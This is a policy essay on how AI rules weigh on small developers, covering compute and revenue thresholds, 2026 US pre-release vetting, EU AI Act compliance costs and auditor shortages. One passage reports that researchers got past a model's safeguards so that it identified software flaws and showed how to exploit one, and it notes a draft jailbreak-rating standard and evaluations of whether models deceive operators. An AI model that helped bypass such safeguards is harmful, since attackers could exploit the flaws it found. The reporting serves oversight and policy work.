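If the threshold is a tenth of the largest model's training compute, a model's coverage depends on what other companies do. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest model before February 2025 took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, so the threshold would have been 5.0 × 10²⁴. Then xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, which would have raised the threshold ninefold at the next review. A new model the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, would have been covered in January and exempt by summer, though no less dangerous. Regulators would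 also have to know how much compute the leading developer used, which it may prefer to keep secret.

Kumar and Manning point out that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its lead over others. Absolute scale seems more relevant for a model that could help somebody build a weapon. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed threshold for cheap duties, such as notifying the regulator, and raise the threshold for expensive duties as the largest models grow.

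### Is compliance a small share of the cost?

Belfield defends compute thresholds by arguing that any company able to afford a training run above the threshold can afford the paperwork, so compliance would be a small fraction of development costs. He gives no figure, so this example assumes that the full duties take ten specialists at $300,000 each, or $3 million a year. The table compares this with the cost of the smallest training run above each threshold, using the prices calculated earlier.

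| Line | Training cost in 2024 | Compliance as a share | Training cost in 2028 | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | $8.3 million | 36% | $1.1 million | about 270% |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | $83 million | 3.6% | $11 million | 27% |

For a training run that cost $1 billion, the share would be 0.3%. Belfield's argument therefore holds for the leading developers wherever lawmakers set the threshold, and it held fairly well at 10²⁶ when he wrote. It gets weaker each year the threshold stays the same. Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time so that it would affect only a few systems.

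The shares in the table are on the high side because they count only the final training run, and developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and salaries. Even if the full cost were five times that of the final run, the share for the EU's line in 2028 would be more than half. A regulator could lower that share by asking less of smaller developers. The real cost may also be far above or below $3 million.

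The two state laws don't depend on this argument, because their most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A cost of $3 million a year would be less than 0.6% of such a developer's revenue. The EU has no revenue threshold for systemic-risk models, so a start-up with $20 million in revenue could have to spend 15% of it.

### Academics, open models and firms that modify them

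Some developers have little or no revenue to cover compliance costs. No university is likely to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOPs today, but a national research project might do it for $11 million in 2028. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, but California does not.

Developers who release open-weight models for free are in a similar position, since the people who benefit don't pay them. The AI Act excuses free and open-source models from its technical documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk, so the exemption ends at 10²⁵ FLOPs, where the duties become expensive. A full exemption would be hard to justify, since a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after finding a danger. Paying for the developer's safety tests would help more and leave the safeguard in place.

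Many small firms don't train large models but adapt someone else's. The state laws count the compute for the original training and later modifications together, which could have put anyone who adapts a frontier model over the threshold. California avoided this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold themselves. A start-up that uses 10²² FLOPs to adapt a model trained with 10²⁶ isn't covered. Under the EU's guidelines, a firm generally takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

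These rules protect small firms but leave a gap when a modification makes a model more dangerous. The business groups that opposed SB 53 wanted it to state that the original developer was not responsible for substantial changes made by others. With that provision, neither the original developer nor a small modifier would have to assess the changed model.

### Staying below the line

A threshold can also discourage growth, because a firm that crosses it takes on all the new duties at once. Evidence for this comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US accounting law of 2002. From 2004, companies whose outside shareholders held stock worth at least $75 million had to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. Regulators repeatedly postponed the duty for smaller companies. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some of those companies kept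 themselves small by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and reporting lower earnings than comparable firms. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu later used the clustering of companies just below several such thresholds to estimate that the rules cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value.

AI companies have less reason to stay below a revenue threshold. Suppose the duties apply above $500 million in revenue and cost $3 million a year, and a firm makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. An extra $15 million in sales pays for the duties, so a firm gains by staying below the threshold only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $515 million. A firm whose revenue doubles every year grows through that range in about two weeks. Slow-growing firms near the threshold could be tempted, but phasing in the duties between $500 million and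 $1 billion would remove most of the temptation.

A compute threshold is easier to stay under because the developer chooses the size of the run and could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes four ways, identified by other researchers, to make up for the missing training compute: adapting a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOPs of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model does more work on each answer.

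Regulators would have trouble catching a developer that understated its compute. No regulator has an independent technical way to check the reported figure, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Large companies probably have the most to gain from running a model for longer on every question, since that also takes a lot of computing.

### Compute, revenue, capability or the whole company

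Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers should regulate companies instead of models. They suggest, as an example, covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The table compares this criterion with the other main criteria.

| Criterion | Accuracy | Cost of applying it | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Finds the largest models, but misses abilities gained in other ways | Low, if regulators trust the developer's figures | Spares them at first, but a fixed line reaches them later |
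| Revenue | Poor guide to risk | Very low, since firms already keep accounts | Spares them until they have many customers |
| Tested capability | Most direct, if the tests are good | High, with disputes over results | May make them pay for tests to prove that they are exempt |
| Company's AI spending | Covers security, internal use and groups of small models, but misses cheap dangerous models | Fairly low, once accountants agree on what counts | Spares all but the best-funded |

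Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against using training compute to decide which developers a rule covers, partly because lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing that produces artificial training data, and different states might decide differently. They also argue that a compute threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. A company could also cause harm without a dangerous model of its own, for example by letting a foreign government steal its training methods.

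Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule triggered by dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them. The rule would also take effect late, since the abilities appear during training. Testing for them still seems useful as a second step. Lawmakers can use a compute or spending threshold to decide who has to test, and the results to decide who has to take expensive precautions. A small developer would then pay for those precautions only if tests showed its model was dangerous.

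A threshold based on company-wide spending can miss influential developers, as Bommasani and colleagues described, because a firm like DeepSeek may build an influential model for much less than $1 billion. But spending handles two cases better than revenue does. A start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing has no revenue, so California would treat it as a small frontier developer. The oil company Aramco has large revenue, and Epoch AI's list includes a model it trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. If Aramco trained a model with ten times as much compute, the state laws could treat it as a large frontier developer even if AI remained a minor part of its business.

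The state laws' combination of compute and revenue seems reasonable for expensive duties because it keeps the burden ratio low. But a dangerous model from a well-funded start-up with little revenue receives little scrutiny. Letting developers qualify for the top tier through either revenue or AI spending would close most of that gap without reaching small firms.

### Public computing

Exempting small developers from a rule doesn't help them pay for chips, so SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing. The law only sets up the planning, which can't start until the legislature funds it. A 14-member consortium from universities, labor unions, public-interest groups and the technology field would then design the cluster, which should belong to the University of California if possible. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027.

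A public cluster would probably not create new rivals to the leading companies. If it had 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second, training one model with 10²⁶ FLOPs would occupy the whole cluster for about 290 days. Testing existing models takes far less computation, so the cluster could serve many research groups at once and run the safety tests that small developers can't afford.

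Whoever allocates the computing time would decide which outsiders get help, much as the issuers of web tokens would decide who can browse freely. The University of California may accept private donations for CalCompute, and AI companies are obvious donors, so the consortium will have to decide whether donors get any say in who uses the machines.

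## Requiring government approval before release

A developer with only a reporting duty can release a model as soon as it has done the paperwork. In California and New York, for example, a frontier developer publishes its basic report with the new model and doesn't need permission. Under licensing, the developer must also wait until an official agrees, either because a law requires permission or because the government has made it too risky to go ahead without it.

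Waiting for approval costs a small firm more, relative to its size, than a large one. Suppose a start-up has $24 million in the bank, spends $2 million a month and is about to release its first product. A 30-day wait uses up 8% of its cash, and a 90-day wait uses up 25%. A large developer with revenue of $40 billion a year might lose $500 million in sales if its new model came out a month late, but that is only 1.25% of its annual revenue, and its older models keep selling in the meantime. A wait of unknown length is worst for the start-up, because its investors can't tell how much money it will need.

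### The case for making developers wait

A report can't undo the harm from a model that has already been released. The developer also profits from an early release, while other people bear much of the damage if criminals use the model to break into hospitals or banks. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in the newsletter Transformer, argues that private companies should not decide what risks society has to bear.

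Some developers agree. On the day it had to withdraw its two best models, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no lab should decide alone, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.

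Delaying a release can also help when nobody changes the model. If a model finds software flaws faster than people can, giving it to defenders a month early lets them find and fix some of those flaws before attackers can use it.

### What the US government did in 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the test is classified, developers can't work out for themselves whether a model qualifies, as they could with a compute threshold.

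Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early. Trump added a disclaimer that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Just Security points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public then has to wait.

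Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

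Anthropic later explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable's users regained access on July 1, after 19 days.

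The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, Cybersecurity Dive reported. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

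Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed selected companies on it on August 4. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to three people cited in Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

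### Why analysts call it licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the framework "de facto" licensing.

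A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve AI releases by private companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). OpenAI also described its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case.

A voluntary process works like a license if companies expect a penalty for refusing. Transformer notes that an official told Axios the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause its release, and that the export controls followed. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back, and the company complied. OpenAI may have had its own reasons, but any developer watching would have concluded that refusing was dangerous. Calling the process licensing therefore seems fair, but it would stop being fair if a leading developer released a covered model over the government's objections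 without penalty.

### Does it favor the largest developers?

Twenty-eight organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump in a September 9 letter to publish the framework. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. None appears to be an AI developer, so the letter is outside groups' argument on behalf of small firms.

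The facts behind the letter are fairly solid. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meeting. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* explains that developers who know the rules have an advantage because they can build for them, while others have to guess. The order allows a small developer to ask the government whether its model is covered, but the developer still wouldn't have seen the test.

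The largest developers also had a limited part in shaping the process. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the June order. But according to Semafor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details on the day of the meeting.

The restrictions are evidence of the opposite, because they fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, which both lost sales while their competitors carried on. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the framework also exempts open-weight models. Many smaller developers release their models that way, so they avoid the wait for approval. The exemption also weakens the safety argument for requiring approval, because no developer could withdraw an open-weight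 model as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

Most of the harm to small developers is still a prediction, and none of them appears to have said publicly that it delayed or canceled a release because of the framework. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models endorsed by the government, which would make the exemption a disadvantage. Just Security expects a process that depends on officials' discretion to favor insiders, and notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was already urging companies to approach agencies early to position themselves as trusted partners. That advice is most useful to companies that can pay for lobbyists.

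Small companies that build products on other firms' models have probably been affected more. Those that relied on Fable lost access without warning, and around 20 selected companies got GPT-5.6 almost two weeks before everyone else. Nobody seems to have measured how much this hurt small companies.

The secrecy would matter most to a small company that has a closed model and is catching up with the leaders. It would need to know the rules before other small developers do, but it would have to plan its release and raise money without seeing them.

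### What drug approval did to small companies

The United States has required approval for new drugs for decades. In fiscal year 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. That is 47% of a $10 million annual budget but about 0.01% of $50 billion in revenue. The FDA therefore waives the fee for a company's first application if the company has fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market. Affiliates' employees count toward the limit, so a large firm can't get the waiver through a small subsidiary.

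The fee is a small part of the burden. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial used to support a new drug's approval cost $19 million, and many drugs need more than one such trial. Companies spend far more on drugs that fail before approval.

In a 1990 study, Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the effects of FDA regulation on firms of different sizes. Small companies' research productivity collapsed. Large companies' productivity fell less, and reduced competition from small companies raised their sales enough to offset the loss. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that an approval requirement can entrench incumbents, and it fits Salop and Scheffman's account of how a dominant firm can gain from a costly rule.

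By 2021, however, small companies working without a larger partner accounted for 65% of drugs in development worldwide, up from about a third in 2001, according to the data company IQVIA. Approval was required throughout that period, so it doesn't prevent small firms from inventing drugs. Venture capital and advances in biotechnology helped them, as did the option of selling a promising drug to a large company that could pay for the final trials. Large companies still sell most of the drugs.

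Thirty days of government testing costs AI developers far less than years of clinical trials cost drug companies, but each day of delay matters more to AI developers. A drug usually sells for more than a decade before generic copies arrive, so a one-year review uses up a modest share of that time. If an AI model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of its lead.

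### Designing an approval process that small developers can survive

The table compares the US arrangement for AI with drug approval on the features that matter most to a small applicant.

| Feature | AI models, 2026 | New drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Classified test, unpublished framework | Published standards |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days before partners get the model, none for public release | Target of 10 months after the application is accepted, or 6 for priority drugs |
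| If the agency is silent | Unclear | The drug stays off the market |
| Fee | None in the order | About $4.7 million, waived for a small company's first application |
| Appeal | The order creates no right that a company can enforce | Hearing, then a federal court |

*Published criteria* would help small developers at almost no cost to the government. The best argument for secrecy is that adversaries could learn what the reviewers check, though The Next Web notes that the administration has not made this argument publicly. But *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that officials could publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria while keeping sensitive details classified.

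The government also needs a published standard for pulling a model that is already on sale. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. The standard looks useful, but the largest companies are writing it, so a regulator should ask smaller developers whether they can meet it before adopting it.

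*A fixed deadline* makes the wait for approval predictable. Regulators need enough staff to meet deadlines, so in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. Congress's audit office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. An AI agency with a deadline but too little funding would probably either miss the deadline or review models less carefully.

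*Automatic release if the agency is silent* makes the deadline credible, but it can also let dangerous products through. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. A less persistent reviewer might have let it through. Congress ended automatic approval for new drugs in 1962, but a company may still begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the FDA stops it.

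A similar split could work for AI. A model that scores low on a quick initial test could be released automatically after, say, 30 days. One that scores high would need an explicit decision from the agency, which could extend its deadline once if it gave written reasons. An open-weight model would justify a longer review than a hosted model of the same ability.

Free government testing spares a small developer the cost of hiring evaluators, but the review can still take up its staff and computers. Anthropic promised technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators and a "significant" allocation of computing for government testing and research. A small firm could not match that, and if evaluators came to expect it, the review would carry a large fixed cost beyond any official fee. The agency should therefore supply its own computing. Nolan also cites a report that submitted models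 would be kept in high-security environments, with limited access for the developer's own employees. A large company can move those employees to another model for a month, but a start-up may have only one model.

*Fee waivers* matter only if the government starts charging for approval. The FDA's 500-employee limit for waivers would be a poor test for AI, where a company with 50 employees can raise billions of dollars. Total spending on AI, including money from parent companies, would be a better test.

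A way to appeal matters most to companies without government connections. Anthropic restored its models after 19 days of work with the government, and it was already dealing with the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. An unknown developer would first have to find out whom to contact. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

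In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a film censor had to either license a film within a short, fixed time or go to court to stop it, and had to prove the case there. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. If the *Freedman* rule applied to AI, the government would have to start the lawsuit and pay for it, and a start-up that heard nothing by the deadline could release its model.

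## Requiring audits and paperwork

Most AI rules let a company release its product without an official's approval, as long as it keeps records, tests the product and, in some cases, pays an outside auditor. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest such duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. The costs of these duties grow in different ways.

| Duty | What the company does | What drives the cost |
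|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Writes and follows procedures for design, data and corrections | Mostly fixed, with some growth as staff numbers rise |
| Documentation | Describes each system's design, data and limits | Number of products |
| Testing | Measures accuracy, bias and resistance to attack | Number of products and major updates |
| Outside audit | Pays an auditor to inspect the procedures and each product's file | Fixed fee, plus a charge per product |
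| Incident reporting | Collects complaints and reports serious harm | Fixed at first, then number of users |

A startup with one product and few users pays mainly the fixed costs of compliance. The most detailed estimates come from a study for the European Commission by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. It estimates first-year costs for a company of up to 100 employees that has no quality management system and wants to certify one product. It treats about half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and assumes the rest rises with the number of staff. The first row below applies this formula to a company of five.

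| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €172,000–244,000 | €34,000–49,000 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,600–4,000 |

The formula probably overstates the cost for the smallest company, because it includes €62,400 for a full-time employee to look after the system. A five-person company would more likely share the job among its staff or hire a consultant. A second product adds only €13,000 to €37,500, which favors companies that already have several products.

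### Where the 17% and the €400,000 came from

The often-repeated claim that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI comes from Renda and colleagues, who based their estimate on a hypothetical average AI system worth €170,000. They estimated that meeting the Act's main requirements would take 343 hours of work, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Security testing, extra data and a fifth of an employee's time added €18,300. The total, €29,277 a year, is 17.22% of the system's value, and applies to a company that had met none of the requirements before. After allowing for what companies already do, they put the cost at €18,629, or 11%.

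Mueller publicized a much larger number in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, responded in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the study's 17% figure to all AI investment, although the study expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. The study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification.

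The 17% is also a poor guide to any particular company, because it divides the cost by the value of one system rather than the company's revenue, and paperwork doesn't grow in proportion to a system's value. The Italian consulting firm Intellera (2022) compared ways to estimate the cost for one small provider with revenue of about €23 million. Treating compliance as a fixed proportion of the AI's market value gave a cost of €3.98 million and a need for 71 full-time staff. Intellera's own method gave €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue, and fewer than three staff. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still cites the percentage, as up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system.

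Mueller presented €400,000, the top of the range for the 100-person company in the table above, as the possible cost to a small business. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the estimate came from an expert on medical devices and was the maximum for a company building its quality system from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it misleading to count that system because most AI companies already had one. Mueller replied that the system was a real cost. Both have a point, since the Commission's assumption fits an established manufacturer much better than a new software company.

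The final Act also lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. That removes the auditor's fees, roughly €77,000 to €114,000 of the first-year cost, and leaves about €187,000 to €287,000.

### How $10,000 became $344,000

*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu 2023) describes what PerceptIn, a startup that made small self-driving vehicles, spent on satisfying regulators. Wu was its chief operating officer and Liu its chief executive. For a pilot in a European city, the company budgeted 20 working days and $10,000. Officials wanted a plan for 40 risky scenarios, and each answer led to more questions, so the work took 400 days and cost $200,000. In China, which had no rules for such vehicles yet, the company spent $25,000 a month on a test site to convince officials. In Japan it spent $500,000 over two years, partly on a marketing campaign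 to win the government's confidence.

The $344,000 is the average compliance cost of a PerceptIn deployment project, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. A commentary in Fortune paired this average with the European pilot's $10,000 budget and presented both as the cost of navigating America's AI regulations. None of the three projects that Wu and Liu described was in the United States. The projects also involved vehicles driving among pedestrians, so the figures are weak evidence of what a documentation law costs a software company. Wu and Liu blamed the costs on the lack of a standard procedure and wanted one set of rules worldwide, which does support the commentary's call for uniform rules.

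The commentary also warns that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs would turn a startup's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. The same figures appear in Wu and Liu's paper, where they come from a simulation with invented inputs. The simulated startup has revenue of $2 million, and its fixed costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000. The "tech giant" it is compared with has revenue of only $20 million, and its margin falls from 22% to 20%.

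### One duty, two companies

The numbers in this example are still invented, but the firm sizes are more realistic and the rates are close to those of Renda and colleagues. A startup has revenue of €2 million, one product and 10,000 users. A large firm has revenue of €5 billion, 40 products and 50 million users.

| Duty | Rate | Startup | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Larger system for the large firm | €150,000 | €3,000,000 |
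| Documentation | €20,000 per product | €20,000 | €800,000 |
| Testing | €15,000 per product | €15,000 | €600,000 |
| Outside audit | Inspection, plus €5,000 per product | €65,000 | €800,000 |
| Incident reporting | €10,000, plus 2 cents per user | €10,200 | €1,010,000 |
| Total | | €260,200 | €6,210,000 |
| Burden ratio | | 13% | 0.12% |

The large firm pays 24 times as much, but the startup's burden ratio is about 100 times as high. Quality management and the audit make up 83% of the startup's costs. In the second year, the startup no longer has to build its procedures, and its costs fall to about €97,000, or 4.8% of revenue. A startup that survives the first year can probably manage the later costs, so help is most useful at the beginning.

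For developers of large general-purpose models, compliance costs are a much smaller share. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated them at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital cost of building the model. The estimate was based on a draft of the Act and assumed five full-time staff for three months and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

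The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems that serve as safety parts of products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028.

The Omnibus also extended some relief for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. These companies can write simpler technical documentation and scale their quality systems to their size, and they face lower maximum fines. For most violations of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a smaller company, the maximum is the lower of the two, so the startup with €2 million in revenue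 could be fined at most €60,000.

Lawyers at White & Case think that smaller firms will still have to meet most of the substantive requirements, and that the delay doesn't reduce the work much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. ACT, a trade group for small developers, wrote in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that the law addressed several of its members' concerns but left gaps. In the example above, halving the cost of documentation would save the startup only €10,000. The looser quality management rules could save much more, depending on how little work regulators accept as proportionate.

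Delaying the duties can also favor incumbents. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to do all the paperwork first. An end date for the exemption would remove that advantage.

### Who can audit a frontier model

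California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53, but the largest American developers have since promised to hire auditors. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would do so by December 31, Reuters reported. The promise carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The auditors will check the companies' internal controls against minimum standards that are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

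Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models. The code makes an exception if a company searches properly and can't find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that the drafters expected a shortage.

Auditing a frontier developer takes several skills that few organizations combine. Accounting and certification firms can check whether a company follows its own procedures, and many security firms can look for ways to steal its models. Far fewer organizations can test whether a model could help build a biological weapon or deceive its operators. The nonprofit METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have done such tests. There is no official register, but perhaps a dozen or two organizations have tested unreleased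 frontier models, and most of them examine one or two dangers rather than the whole company.

The audited company usually pays for the audit, and an auditor that earns most of its income from six clients has a strong reason not to upset any of them. METR has declined payment for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the government institutes.

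A shortage of auditors can also make small developers wait longer. Suppose ten qualified teams can each do four audits a year. If the six companies need five audits each, they take up 30 of the 40 places. They can also offer repeat business, so an auditor would have reason to serve them before a startup with one model. If a law then required every developer to be audited, some startups would have to wait until the next year, however much money they had.

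### What happened with medical devices

This has already happened to makers of medical devices in Europe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while it held a valid certificate. Its auditor had checked the quality system and paperwork, and the company hid the silicone during visits. After the scandal broke in 2010, the EU wrote a stricter regulation, which took effect in 2021. It requires private auditors called notified bodies to certify all but the lowest-risk devices, and the notified bodies themselves needed new authorization.

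By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. Companies still relied on about 22,800 certificates from the old system, and about 17,000 of those would expire in the first five months of 2024. At that pace, notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. It also found that up to 30% of small and medium-sized manufacturers had no notified body.

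More than half of the companies in MedTech Europe's 2022 survey planned to withdraw some products. The association wants lighter rules, the companies may not have carried out their plans, and some of the devices may have been outdated anyway. But pediatric heart specialists also warned that manufacturers were giving up specialized catheters for children, which sell in numbers too small to easily cover a fixed certification cost.

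In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for riskier medical devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. This kept existing products on sale but didn't help new companies, whose first devices still needed certificates under the new rules. Lawmakers could have avoided much of the damage by requiring the new certificates only once auditors had enough capacity, for example when the average wait fell below six months.

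The Omnibus includes measures to increase the supply of AI auditors. Notified bodies can apply once for authorization under both the AI Act and a product law, and some already authorized under product laws can assess high-risk AI while they wait for authorization under the AI Act. But these bodies also certify medical devices, so AI companies may join an already long queue.

### Certificates that the law doesn't require

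An exemption for small companies may not help if their customers ask for the same proof. Banks and hospitals often want software suppliers to have an information security certificate, and some may want one for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Asking takes the buyer almost no effort and protects it if something goes wrong. The €400,000 estimate, for example, includes €62,550 for setting up and auditing an information security system, which Renda and colleagues included because they expected it to become best practice. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI buyers make such demands.

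These certificates may do little for safety. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modeled a vendor that chooses how much evidence to show buyers and how much to spend on preventing harm. Buyers won't purchase below a certain level of visible evidence, so the vendor supplies exactly that much. How much harm it prevents depends on its chance of getting caught:

*e* = (*F*/*k*) × (*H* + *Δ*)

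Here *e* is the effort to prevent harm, *F* is the penalty, *k* is the cost of that effort, *H* is the exposure from the vendor's evidence and the buyer's own checks, and *Δ* is the exposure from independent audits.

In their example, the system would cause harm 60% of the time without precautions. When customers find it hard to switch suppliers and nobody audits independently, the vendor lowers this only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, because buyers who can leave have more reason to check. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism fits the breast implant case, in which the company produced the right documents and the auditor didn't test the silicone. Requiring only paperwork can therefore burden small vendors without making products much safer.

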